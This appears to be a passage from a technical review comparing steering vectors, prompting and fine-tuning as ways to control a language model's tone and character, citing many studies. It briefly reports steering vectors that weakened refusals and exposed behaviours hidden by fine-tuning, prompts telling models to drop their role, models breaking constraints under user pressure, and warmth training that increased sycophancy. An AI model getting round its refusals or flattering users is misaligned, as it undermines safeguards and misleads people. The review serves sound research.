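The clearest measured result comes from a smaller model, Qwen-1.8B, and a single arithmetic prompt. The prompt included an example problem answered without working. The unsteered model followed this pattern and got only 11% of new problems right. Seven of the 32 vectors learned from the prompt made the model write out its working, and one of them raised accuracy on new problems to 63%, even though the search was given no examples of step-by-step reasoning. On the original prompt, though, the steered model gave a wrong answer before working out the right one.

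In other experiments, the search found vectors that weakened a model's refusals and brought out some, but not all, of the behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden.

Mack also tried replacing the vector with a small adapter, a trainable change to one layer's weights, so that the push could vary with the text. One adapter led the small model to do its arithmetic in Portuguese, but it also introduced mistakes that varied with the numbers in the problem. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* reports a later version with 20 adapters trained on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Five of them corresponded to a single vector with a recognisable effect.

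In these experiments, 4 of 32, 7 of 32 and 5 of 20 results were useful. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because the experiments had different standards for what was useful. But most results in each search were of little use, so someone still has to pick out the good ones, as with sparse features.

Making vectors perpendicular does not guarantee that they do different things. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) started from one vector that the search had found, looked for others perpendicular to it with similar effects, and found more than 800. A search for 32 perpendicular vectors could therefore return the same behaviour many times.

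### Deep causal transcoding

Mack's later method, deep causal transcoding, models the change in the target layer as well as measuring its size. It approximates the change as a sum:

change(*θ*) ≈ *α*₁*σ*(*v*₁ · *θ*)*u*₁ + *α*₂*σ*(*v*₂ · *θ*)*u*₂ + …

Each *v* is a direction in the source layer, and the matching *u* is the direction in which the target layer moves in response. The number *α* is the strength of the link, and the function *σ* describes how the response grows with the push. For example, the map diag(3, 1) needs two terms, with *σ*(*x*) = *x*. One has strength 3 and links (1, 0) to itself, and the other has strength 1 and links (0, 1) to itself. To steer the model, one adds a *v* at the source layer. One can instead remove a *u* from the model's later computations, since the method also supplies each *u*.

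The choice of *σ* matters because a linear search can blend concepts. Suppose later layers respond separately to (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the two responses are perpendicular. A push of length 1 along either direction has a total effect of 1.17, because it also partly triggers the other response. A push halfway between them, along (0.89, 0.45), has an effect of 1.26, so a search for the largest effect would return a mixture of the two concepts. If the responses instead grow exponentially, with *σ*(*x*) = e*ˣ* − 1, and the push has length 4, the effect is about 55 along either concept and only 49 halfway between them. The search would then no longer return the halfway mixture.

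Mack compared linear, quadratic and exponential versions of the method on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, using 2 to 16 prompts to learn the directions. Mack then measured how strongly the best vector produced one chosen behaviour on new prompts. The exponential version did best at every number of prompts, and using more than about 12 brought no further gain. However, Mack picked the best vector by scoring all the candidates for that behaviour on 32 prompts, including those used to learn the directions. The comparison shows that the method can produce a good vector for a known target, if somebody can recognise that vector.

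The newer method is also faster. It typically learns 512 directions together and often converges within about 10 rounds, whereas the original search could need 100 to 1,000 steps for each vector. A calibration procedure sets the length *R* according to how far the response departs from linear. One setting worked on several models of about 7 billion parameters, but in one test the calibrated length was too small to have a meaningful effect, so Mack quadrupled it.

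In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, Mack adds that, with ten or more prompts, the method is good at finding many vectors for the most "salient" concept in them. This is useful if someone wants to control that concept, but the main objection to such methods is that the concept they want to control is often a different one.

### Prominent directions and wanted ones

Researchers have developed this objection most fully for a different method, contrast-consistent search (CCS). Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model treats as true without relying on its outputs or on human labels. CCS reads activations without changing them, but like Mack and Turner's search, it chooses a direction by a general property.

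For CCS that property is logical consistency. Burns and colleagues took yes-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and made two texts from each, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". One of the two must be true, but nobody marks which. They recorded the activations for both texts and subtracted the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that turns an activation into a probability that the text is true. With *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, the training minimises the average of

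(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term rules out the easy solution of giving every text a probability of one half.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

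The top two rows give opposite answers but have the same loss, so the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the method using whichever reading was more accurate. Choosing that reading requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose without them.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The drop may come from the unusual format rather than the misleading content, because the model behaved much the same when the added answers were correct.

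Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the question has an even number of words, and do the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to one and are always exactly 0 or 1, so the loss is zero even though the probe doesn't track truth. The loss therefore doesn't favour truth over other properties, and the outcome depends on which features stand out in the activations. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it.

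Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Two standard unsupervised methods sorted the prompts by the random word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. One of the two standard methods was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most.

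Real datasets rarely contain such an obvious distraction, so the researchers also inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a subtler version, Alice habitually answered wrongly about companies but gave no opinion on the current question. Nearly half the CCS probes predicted the answer that fit her habit, while the other methods mostly predicted the right answer. The evidence is therefore more mixed for subtle distractions than for obvious ones.

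*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) explains why CCS follows prominent features. On film reviews, probes trained with the full CCS loss reached 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for the confidence term alone and 60% for the consistency term alone. The confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The consistency term, which encodes the logical structure of truth and was the original reason for expecting CCS to work, contributed much less. The original results had already suggested this, since a version based on PCA, with no consistency term, scored 70.1% against 71.2% for CCS.

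The objection also applies to searches for large downstream effects. In the diag(3, 1) example, the search selects the first coordinate because the later layers amplify it, whatever it represents. Someone who wants the behaviour that the second coordinate controls would not find it by looking for the largest effect.

### Replies to the objection

One reply, which Burns made in 2022, is that there are only a few truth-like features, so people could list them all and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs is consistent too. The findings on steering vectors also count against the reply, because the list would need more than 800 entries for writing code alone.

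Another reply is to repair the methods. Laurito and colleagues (2024) group similar activations before subtracting averages in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, which removes distracting features that separate the groups. Schouten and Bloem look for directions along which the two texts of a pair differ a lot relative to what they share, so a direction can score well without being prominent overall. Their method was about as accurate as CCS and did not depend on a random starting point. CCS was unreliable on some of their datasets, which they traced to pairs that differed in more than one way, but preparing pairs that differ in only one way is a form of supervision.

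They also point out that the direction that best separates true texts from false ones need not be the direction that turns one into the other when added to an activation. The two directions differ when the concept is correlated with something else, so even a probe that classifies perfectly might steer badly.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested unsupervised methods on political statements that could be sorted by either factual accuracy or political leaning, and stated in the prompt which one they wanted. With Llama 3.1 8B, most methods sorted by leaning whichever the prompt asked for. Combining several unsupervised predictors and adding labelled examples from an easier task each helped somewhat, but neither worked reliably. They did not test Mack and Turner's search, so their results apply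 to it only as far as it resembles the methods they tested.

Some preferences may be impossible for any label-free method to discover. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to judge which of two poems was better. As they expected, their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the task could reveal this personal taste.

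The best defence of Mack and Turner's search is that it has a different purpose. An auditor who wants to know what a model might do has no target in mind, so finding something prominent and unexpected is a success. Mack and Turner also suggest using the search to get a quick idea of which behaviours are steerable, before building a labelled dataset for the ones that matter. Every vector it returns at least changes the model's later activations, whereas a CCS probe might detect something the model never uses.

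This reply is convincing for exploration but much less so for control. To make a model more cheerful, someone would have to choose prompts in which mood is the most prominent thing that can change, or sort through hundreds of vectors for one that affects mood and little else.

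## The case for control by prompting

Someone who wants a cheerful model can ask for one in the prompt. The prompt can specify how cheerful the model should be and include exceptions ("Be cheerful, but not when a customer reports a death"). Prompting works even on models whose activations outsiders cannot access, including the strongest commercial ones. Users can change the instruction by editing a sentence, without knowing how the model works.

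An instruction also needs no contrast pairs, no search for a direction and no choice of layer. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation) for an angry reply is just "Always reply in anger" and a limit of two sentences. Steering has to beat a method that takes this little effort, and in *Steering LLMs?* even well-chosen sparse features did not quite match prompting.

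### How a prompt changes activations

Prompts work by changing activations too. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads. For every token *j*, a head computes a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ from that token's activations. The value is the information that later tokens can receive, and the key affects how much of it they get. At a new token, the head computes a query *q* and gives each token so far a weight:

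*w*ⱼ = softmax(*k*ⱼ · *q* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the keys, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted values, multiplied by a fixed matrix *W*, to the new token's residual stream:

*h*′ = *h* + *W*(*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …)

Attention to the prompt adds to the residual stream, as steering does, but the amount varies from token to token. An instruction might receive 40% of a head's weight at one token and 2% at another. A message about a death changes the queries, which gives the model a way to apply the exception in the cheerfulness prompt. A fixed steering vector would add the same amount whatever the message.

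Later tokens may not need to attend to every word of the instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) describes a two-sentence instruction in which the first full stop already carried a complete representation of the task, and the second sentence added to it.

### Instructions, roles and examples

Instructions meant to last a whole conversation usually go in the system prompt. Attention processes the system prompt's tokens like any others, so whether the model follows them over later user messages depends on training.

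A role description, such as "You are a stern headmaster", relies on what the model has learned about such people, so the prompt doesn't have to list every behaviour. It can also bring in unwanted behaviours. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites evidence that expert roles improve performance on some kinds of task but reduce it on tasks that require recalling knowledge.

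Examples in a prompt help when the behaviour is hard to put into words, because they show it directly. They are also labelled data, since somebody has to choose examples that show the behaviour.

Instructions and examples seem to work through partly different mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carried simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. To test a head, they recorded its average output on prompts that specified the task, inserted that average into a run whose prompt gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They kept the 20 best heads and summed their average outputs into one vector.

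When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the vector made from instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, so a fixed addition can reproduce part of an instruction's effect. But the 20 heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only four in common in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and seven in the 3-billion-parameter ones. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding one, which supports the common practice of combining instructions with examples. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice helped about as much.

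### Setting emotion by prompt

Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025), in *AI with Emotions*, tested whether numbers in a prompt can set the emotion a model expresses. Their system prompt told the model to play a character with a given valence and arousal (how activated or sleepy the character feels), each on a scale from −1 to 1. They asked ten open questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?", at each of 12 pairs of values evenly spaced around a circle. This gave 120 answers from each of nine models.

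A separate classifier, trained on Reddit comments, assigned each answer one of 28 labels. Ishikawa and Yoshino placed the emotion labels on the same circle, using positions from the psychologist James Russell, and left out "neutral". The score is the cosine of the angle between the requested emotion and the detected one, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0.5 for an error of 60 degrees and −1 for the opposite emotion. In another version, they specified the emotion with a word, such as "miserable" or "serene", and told the model not to use that word.

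| Model | Emotion given as numbers | Emotion given as a word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.542 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.528 | 0.555 |
| Command R+ | 0.456 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.439 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.319 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.147 | 0.524 |

Every model beat the baseline of 0.061. The classifier scored only 0.680 on human-labelled comments, so it probably accounts for part of the remaining error. GPT-3.5 Turbo did poorly with numbers but well with words, which suggests that it could express the emotions but had trouble interpreting the coordinates. Rewording the prompt can easily fix that kind of failure.

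All 12 points lie at the same distance from the centre, so the experiment tested which emotion a prompt can produce, but not how strongly. The average error of about 60 degrees is also too large to reliably separate neighbours such as joy and excitement. These models are now old, but the results show that prompts could set the general direction of an emotion without training the models to do so.

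Wording also matters when the prompt names the emotion. Sahler and Jentzsch (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 80 questions in each of six emotions. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well a classifier's labels matched the requested emotions. A plain instruction scored 0.738, and most role descriptions lowered the score. Marking off the question with symbols such as triple quotes, without changing the request, lowered the score to between 0.527 and 0.700.

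Examples could help or harm. A prompt with six examples by one human author scored 0.785, the best result. Six examples by a different author, for another question and in another order, scored 0.645, and examples written by a Llama 2 model scored 0.605. The best prompt still gave correct answers to 97.5% of the factual questions, and it outperformed a version of the model fine-tuned on 96 examples, which scored 0.743. This is good evidence for trying a prompt first, but it doesn't show that prompts are always enough. In *VA-DPO*, Kim (2026) used training to bring the emotion of a small Llama model's text 33% closer to a numerical target than a system prompt did.

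### How finely a prompt can set a degree

A prompt can specify a degree, but the model may not distinguish it from nearby ones. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) had a model choose a numerical allocation in response to ten intensity words, running each word 30 times. The ten words produced only five median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 0.50, while "drastically" and "dramatically" both gave 0.70. The broad order was right, with a rank correlation of 0.845. Specifying the degree as a number doesn't necessarily give finer control. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), prompt settings such as "formality: 2/7" changed the style less per step than direct adjustment during generation on 29 of 35 dimensions.

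Classifier-free guidance offers finer control while keeping the instruction in words. As *DIAL* (2026) explains, it computes the probabilities for the next token with and without the instruction, and combines them:

*p* ∝ (*p* without)^(1−*g*) × (*p* with)^*g*

The number *g* sets how strongly the instruction applies, and *g* = 1 is ordinary prompting. Suppose the model is choosing between a cheerful word and a neutral one, and the instruction raises the cheerful word's probability from 20% to 50%. With *g* = 0.5 the probability is 33%, and with *g* = 2 it is 80%.

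Combining the probabilities requires running the model twice for every token. *DIAL* avoids the second run by training a small network to edit the activations so that a single run approximates the combined probabilities. The training uses instructions and requests but no labelled replies, so the prompt, rather than contrast pairs, defines what to steer towards. In its tests, the strength of the requested concept rose steadily with the chosen level.

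### Drift over long conversations

Attention weights add up to one, so an instruction shares them with all the text that follows it. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots stop following their system prompts as a conversation grows. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with a different system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they replaced the latest message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer. Across 200 conversations, adherence fell significantly within the eight rounds. The chatbots also began to follow each other's instructions.

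In a smaller LLaMA2 model, Li and colleagues measured the share of one head's attention that went to the system prompt. The share stayed roughly level within a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If it had fallen only because the number of tokens grew, the decline would have been smooth. Their explanation is that the model's own tokens stay close in direction to those of the instruction, while the other speaker's tokens introduce new directions.

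To test whether the falling share of attention on the system prompt causes the fall in adherence, the researchers also raised that share directly. They changed the share *π* to *π*ᵏ, with *k* between 0 and 1, so that with *k* = 0.5 a share of 4% becomes 20%. Adherence improved, which suggests that attention plays a part in drift, but accuracy on a knowledge test fell somewhat. Repeating the system prompt before the other speaker's messages worked better late in the conversation, but took up much of the model's context window.

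Newer models still drift over long conversations. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations with requests taken from real users, such as "All responses must be snarky". With a single request, accuracy fell by an average of 26% from the first turn to the last, and by no more than 12% in the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. When users added requests one at a time, up to three, accuracy fell by an average of 63%, and by 40% in Gemini. Accuracy returned to its initial level whenever a new request replaced the old one, but then fell faster.

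When a model stops following an instruction, repeating it is an easy remedy. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes evidence that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%.

Some of these failures happen even when the model remembers its instructions. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) had seven models revise research proposals while a simulated user asked for more novelty or another component. When asked, the models restated the original constraints with 97.3% accuracy. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, Llama-3.3-70B stretched or broke a constraint in 93.4% of its runs under this pressure, compared with 7.9% for GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the models' rates ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but GPT-5.4 did best under both judges.

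Most of the cases Opus counted were mild. Among the runs they checked, human raters found outright violations in 36.6% of those under pressure and 7.7% of those with a single request. The results rule out loss of the information but not low attention to it while the model is writing, because asking about the constraints draws the model's attention back to them.

The content of a conversation can affect a model's behaviour more than its length does. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models a long record of real coding work and then asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.3 points lower after this record than after meaningless filler of the same length, on a 3-point scale of how well they kept their usual assistant manner. For example, they named a favourite instead of saying they had no preferences.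 The change appeared early rather than building up gradually, and one short reminder usually reversed it.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) instead measured activations during simulated conversations, and found little drift in coding conversations but much more in therapy-like and philosophical ones. The studies measured different things, so their results for coding do not necessarily conflict. But the large drift in therapy-like conversations is a concern for affective control, since a prompted mood may matter most in emotional conversations.

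### Conflicts with other text

An instruction can also fail because it conflicts with other text. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on incompatible instructions, varying where each instruction appeared but not its wording. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later message, Qwen models followed the later message in most cases. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system messages above user messages, followed the system message in most cases.

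When two instructions in the same message conflicted, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, so putting an instruction last does not always work either. At most 2.92% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged, so a user may not notice that the model has ignored an instruction.

The newest commercial models handle conflicts better. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 and recent Claude Opus models mostly score above 90, while the older GPT-4o scores between 59 and 94. Clearer prompts can also help. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that GPT-5-Mini consistently kept to its goal after researchers made an ambiguous system prompt more explicit.

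Some evidence suggests that prompts and steering can work together. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B predict whether it will follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. Steering along directions learned from such conflicts raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, though the experiment covered only four conflicts in one model.

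### Prompts and steering as changes in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how examples in a prompt and steering combine. They treat the model as having a degree of belief that the situation calls for a certain behaviour, and use "belief" to mean a probability that they infer from its answers. In their account, steering changes how likely the behaviour seems before the model has seen any examples, and the examples then add evidence. With *o* for the odds of the behaviour, the formula is

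log *o* = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*)

Here *m* is the steering strength and *a* is its effect per unit. The constant *b* is the baseline without steering or examples, and is negative for behaviour that the model does not normally produce. *N* is the number of examples and *γ* is the weight of their evidence. The exponent *α*, which is unrelated to steering strength here, makes each additional example count less than the one before. The probability of the behaviour is *o* / (1 + *o*).

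With illustrative values of *b* = −6, *a* = 2, *γ* = 1 and *α* = 0.5, sixteen examples add 4 to the log odds, and steering with *m* = 1 adds 2.

| Examples | Probability without steering | Probability with *m* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |

The contributions add in the log odds but not in the probability. The same steering raises the probability by less than 2 points when there are no examples and by 38 points when there are 16. A push that seems harmless in a short test could therefore change behaviour abruptly in a longer prompt. The behaviour becomes more likely than not once *N* exceeds

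*N*\* = (−(*am* + *b*) / *γ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

which gives 36 examples without steering and 16 with it.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say certain statements, after giving it example answers that fit one of five personas, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and steered with difference-in-means vectors at 29 strengths, averaging over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. For each persona, they fitted the four constants using some of the steering strengths and predicted the results at the others. The correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover point *N*\*. The formula also worked well on Qwen and Gemma models of similar size and on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

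The evidence that the effects add in the log odds is stronger than the evidence for the belief interpretation, because any mechanism that adds them this way would fit equally well. The formula describes averages over many prompts, not individual replies. It fails at large steering strengths, where the answers approach chance, and steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

Within those limits, enough examples can have the same effect as a steering vector, which supports the case for prompting. But the main experiments used yes-or-no answers and examples of the behaviour, so it remains to be tested whether a plain instruction such as "Be cheerful" combines with steering in the same way.

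## The case for control by fine-tuning

Prompts and steering vectors must be applied every time a model runs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new behaviour lasts without prompting the model or editing its activations. Fine-tuning can also produce behaviour that is hard to put into words and too varied for a single steering direction, because it adjusts many weights to match thousands of examples. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models to have a particular character, but neither has published its full method, so outside researchers have built their own versions.

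### How training changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning uses example replies. The model computes a probability for each token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and training adjusts the weights to lower

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the example's *i*th token. If the model gives "wonderful" a probability of 10% where the example has that word, the token adds 2.3 to the loss. At 50% it adds only 0.69.

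Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for each pair is

−log *σ*(*β*(*c*⁺ − *c*⁻)), with *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *c*⁺ is how much the log probability of the preferred reply has changed since training began, *c*⁻ is the same for the rejected reply, and *β* is a constant. Both changes start at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69. With *β* = 0.1, raising the preferred reply's log probability by 6 and lowering the rejected reply's by 4 reduces the loss to 0.31. The rejected replies show the model what to avoid, which good examples alone do not. But the loss depends only on the difference between *c*⁺ and *c*⁻, so training can also lower it by making both replies less likely, as long as the rejected reply's log probability falls more.

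Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. It leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and learns two thin matrices whose product is the update:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% as many. At rank 64 it adjusts 524,288, or 3.1%. (Most implementations also multiply *BA* by a constant.)

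A rank-1 update is similar to steering. *A* is then a single row *a* and *B* a single column *b*, and the matrix's output for an activation *x* becomes

*W*′*x* = *Wx* + (*a* · *x*)*b*

The update adds the direction *b* in proportion to how well *x* matches *a*. With *a* = (0.6, 0.8), it adds 2*b* for the activation (2, 1), 9*b* for (7, 6) and nothing for (4, −3). A steering vector would add the same amount each time. Updates of higher rank can respond to several patterns at once, and researchers usually apply LoRA to many matrices. A model can therefore learn to be cheerful in most conversations and serious in those about a death, if the examples show the difference.

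After training, developers can add *BA* to *W* once and store the result, and the model then runs as fast as before.

### Learning an intervention on activations

Representation fine-tuning lies between steering and training. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, kept all the model's weights fixed and trained a small edit to its activations. Their main version, LoReFT, computes

*h*′ = *h* + *R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*)

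The rows of *R* are a few perpendicular directions of length one, so *Rh* contains the activation's projections on them. *W* and *b*, which belong to the edit and not to the model, compute new values for those projections. *R*ᵀ turns the difference back into a change to the activation. With a single direction *u*, the formula becomes

*h*′ = *h* + (*w* · *h* + *b* − *p*)*u*

where *p* is again the projection of *h* on *u*. This is the operation of fixing a projection, except that the target value *w* · *h* + *b* depends on the activation. Take *u* = (0.6, 0.8), *w* = (0, 1) and *b* = 3. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2 and a target of 4, so it moves to (3.2, 2.6). The activation (7, 6) has a projection of 9 and a target of 9, so it stays where it is.

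Training uses the same data and loss as supervised fine-tuning. Like Mack and Turner's search, it chooses directions by their effect on later computation, but here labelled examples specify the desired effect.

Wu and colleagues edited only a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. The reply changes because its tokens attend to the edited ones. Editing so few tokens keeps the number of trained values small and the extra computation fixed, however long the prompt is. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the number of trained values was 0.031% of the number of model weights, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. In one test, training a model of this size on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

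LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions with short answers but scored lower on arithmetic problems, where the model has to write out its working. Wu and colleagues suggest that the edit loses influence as the reply gets longer, which would also make it harder to hold a mood through a long answer. Their main experiments did not test emotion. LoReFT also lacks one of fine-tuning's main advantages, because the edit has to run every time the model is used. *HEFT* (2025) mentions a later variant, CS-ReFT, which is meant to keep several learned skills from interfering with each other.

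### Training a character

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 characters, including humorous, sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into each of three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each character. For example, the humorous character states that it finds thoughtful ways to bring some levity to serious subjects.

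In the first stage of training, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, and the smaller model being trained answered the same prompts without it. DPO then trained the smaller model to favor the larger model's replies over its own, which in effect transferred the system prompt into the weights. Nobody had to judge individual replies, because the larger model's replies were always labeled preferred and the smaller model's rejected.

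In the second stage, the partly trained model generated text about itself. It produced 10,000 answers to ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts was meant to teach the model details of the character that the constitution leaves out. For instance, the nonchalant Llama generated the claim that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

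The researchers then tried to make the models drop their characters. They added instructions to 500 prompts, such as one to ignore any role-play and answer in a way that felt true to the model's real identity. A classifier guessed from each reply which of the 11 characters the model was meant to have. Models given their character by a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered Llama and Gemma models kept their characters much better, but steered Qwen did poorly. The fine-tuned models did best on average.

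The wording of the test favours fine-tuning, because an instruction to stop role-playing applies to a prompted model's role but not to a trained model's character, which is its default manner. A developer who wants a lasting tone will count the character's persistence as a success, but a user who is tired of the sarcasm and asks for it to stop may not.

Another test put an ordinary reply from the original model in the conversation, followed by "Tell me more". The score is F1, which measures the classifier's accuracy and has a maximum of 1.

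| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The second stage clearly made the character more persistent. But the test used only one follow-up message, while the experiments that found prompts losing their effect ran for up to 50 turns, so it is unclear how much longer a trained character would last than a prompted one.

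Maiya and colleagues also compared coherence. A judge preferred the trained model's reply to the steered model's in 78% of comparisons for Llama, 94% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. It preferred the trained model's reply to the prompted model's in 89%, 93% and 57%, respectively. These numbers should be discounted somewhat because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the preferred replies for training, and the researchers warn of possible bias and circularity. Another reason is that they found the strength of steering difficult to tune. One steered reply about vaccines, in the sarcastic character, turned into a long chain of hyphenated words in capitals, and weaker steering might have avoided this.

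The best evidence that training can fit a complex target is an experiment on the models' preferences. The researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which it had chosen, and a judge inferred the choice from the reply. They ranked about 150 traits from 25,000 such choices, before and after training. The constitutions described only wanted behaviour, but the trained models also chose the opposite traits less often. The "loving" character and the "flourishing" one, which tells hard truths for humanity's good, both became less arrogant. But the loving character was gentler and more contemplative, and the flourishing one was more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87, so models that had been rather different acquired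 much the same character.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training did little harm to general ability, except in the malicious character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But in their results for Qwen, the loving character's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell from 54.7% to 47.4%. It hardly changed in Llama and rose slightly in Gemma.

### Training for warmth

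*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), a study at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports a more consistent loss of accuracy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping their exact meaning and factual content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. The four open models were trained with rank-8 LoRA. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

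The tests had checkable answers. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test.

| Test | Increase in errors after warmth training, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge trivia | 4.9 |

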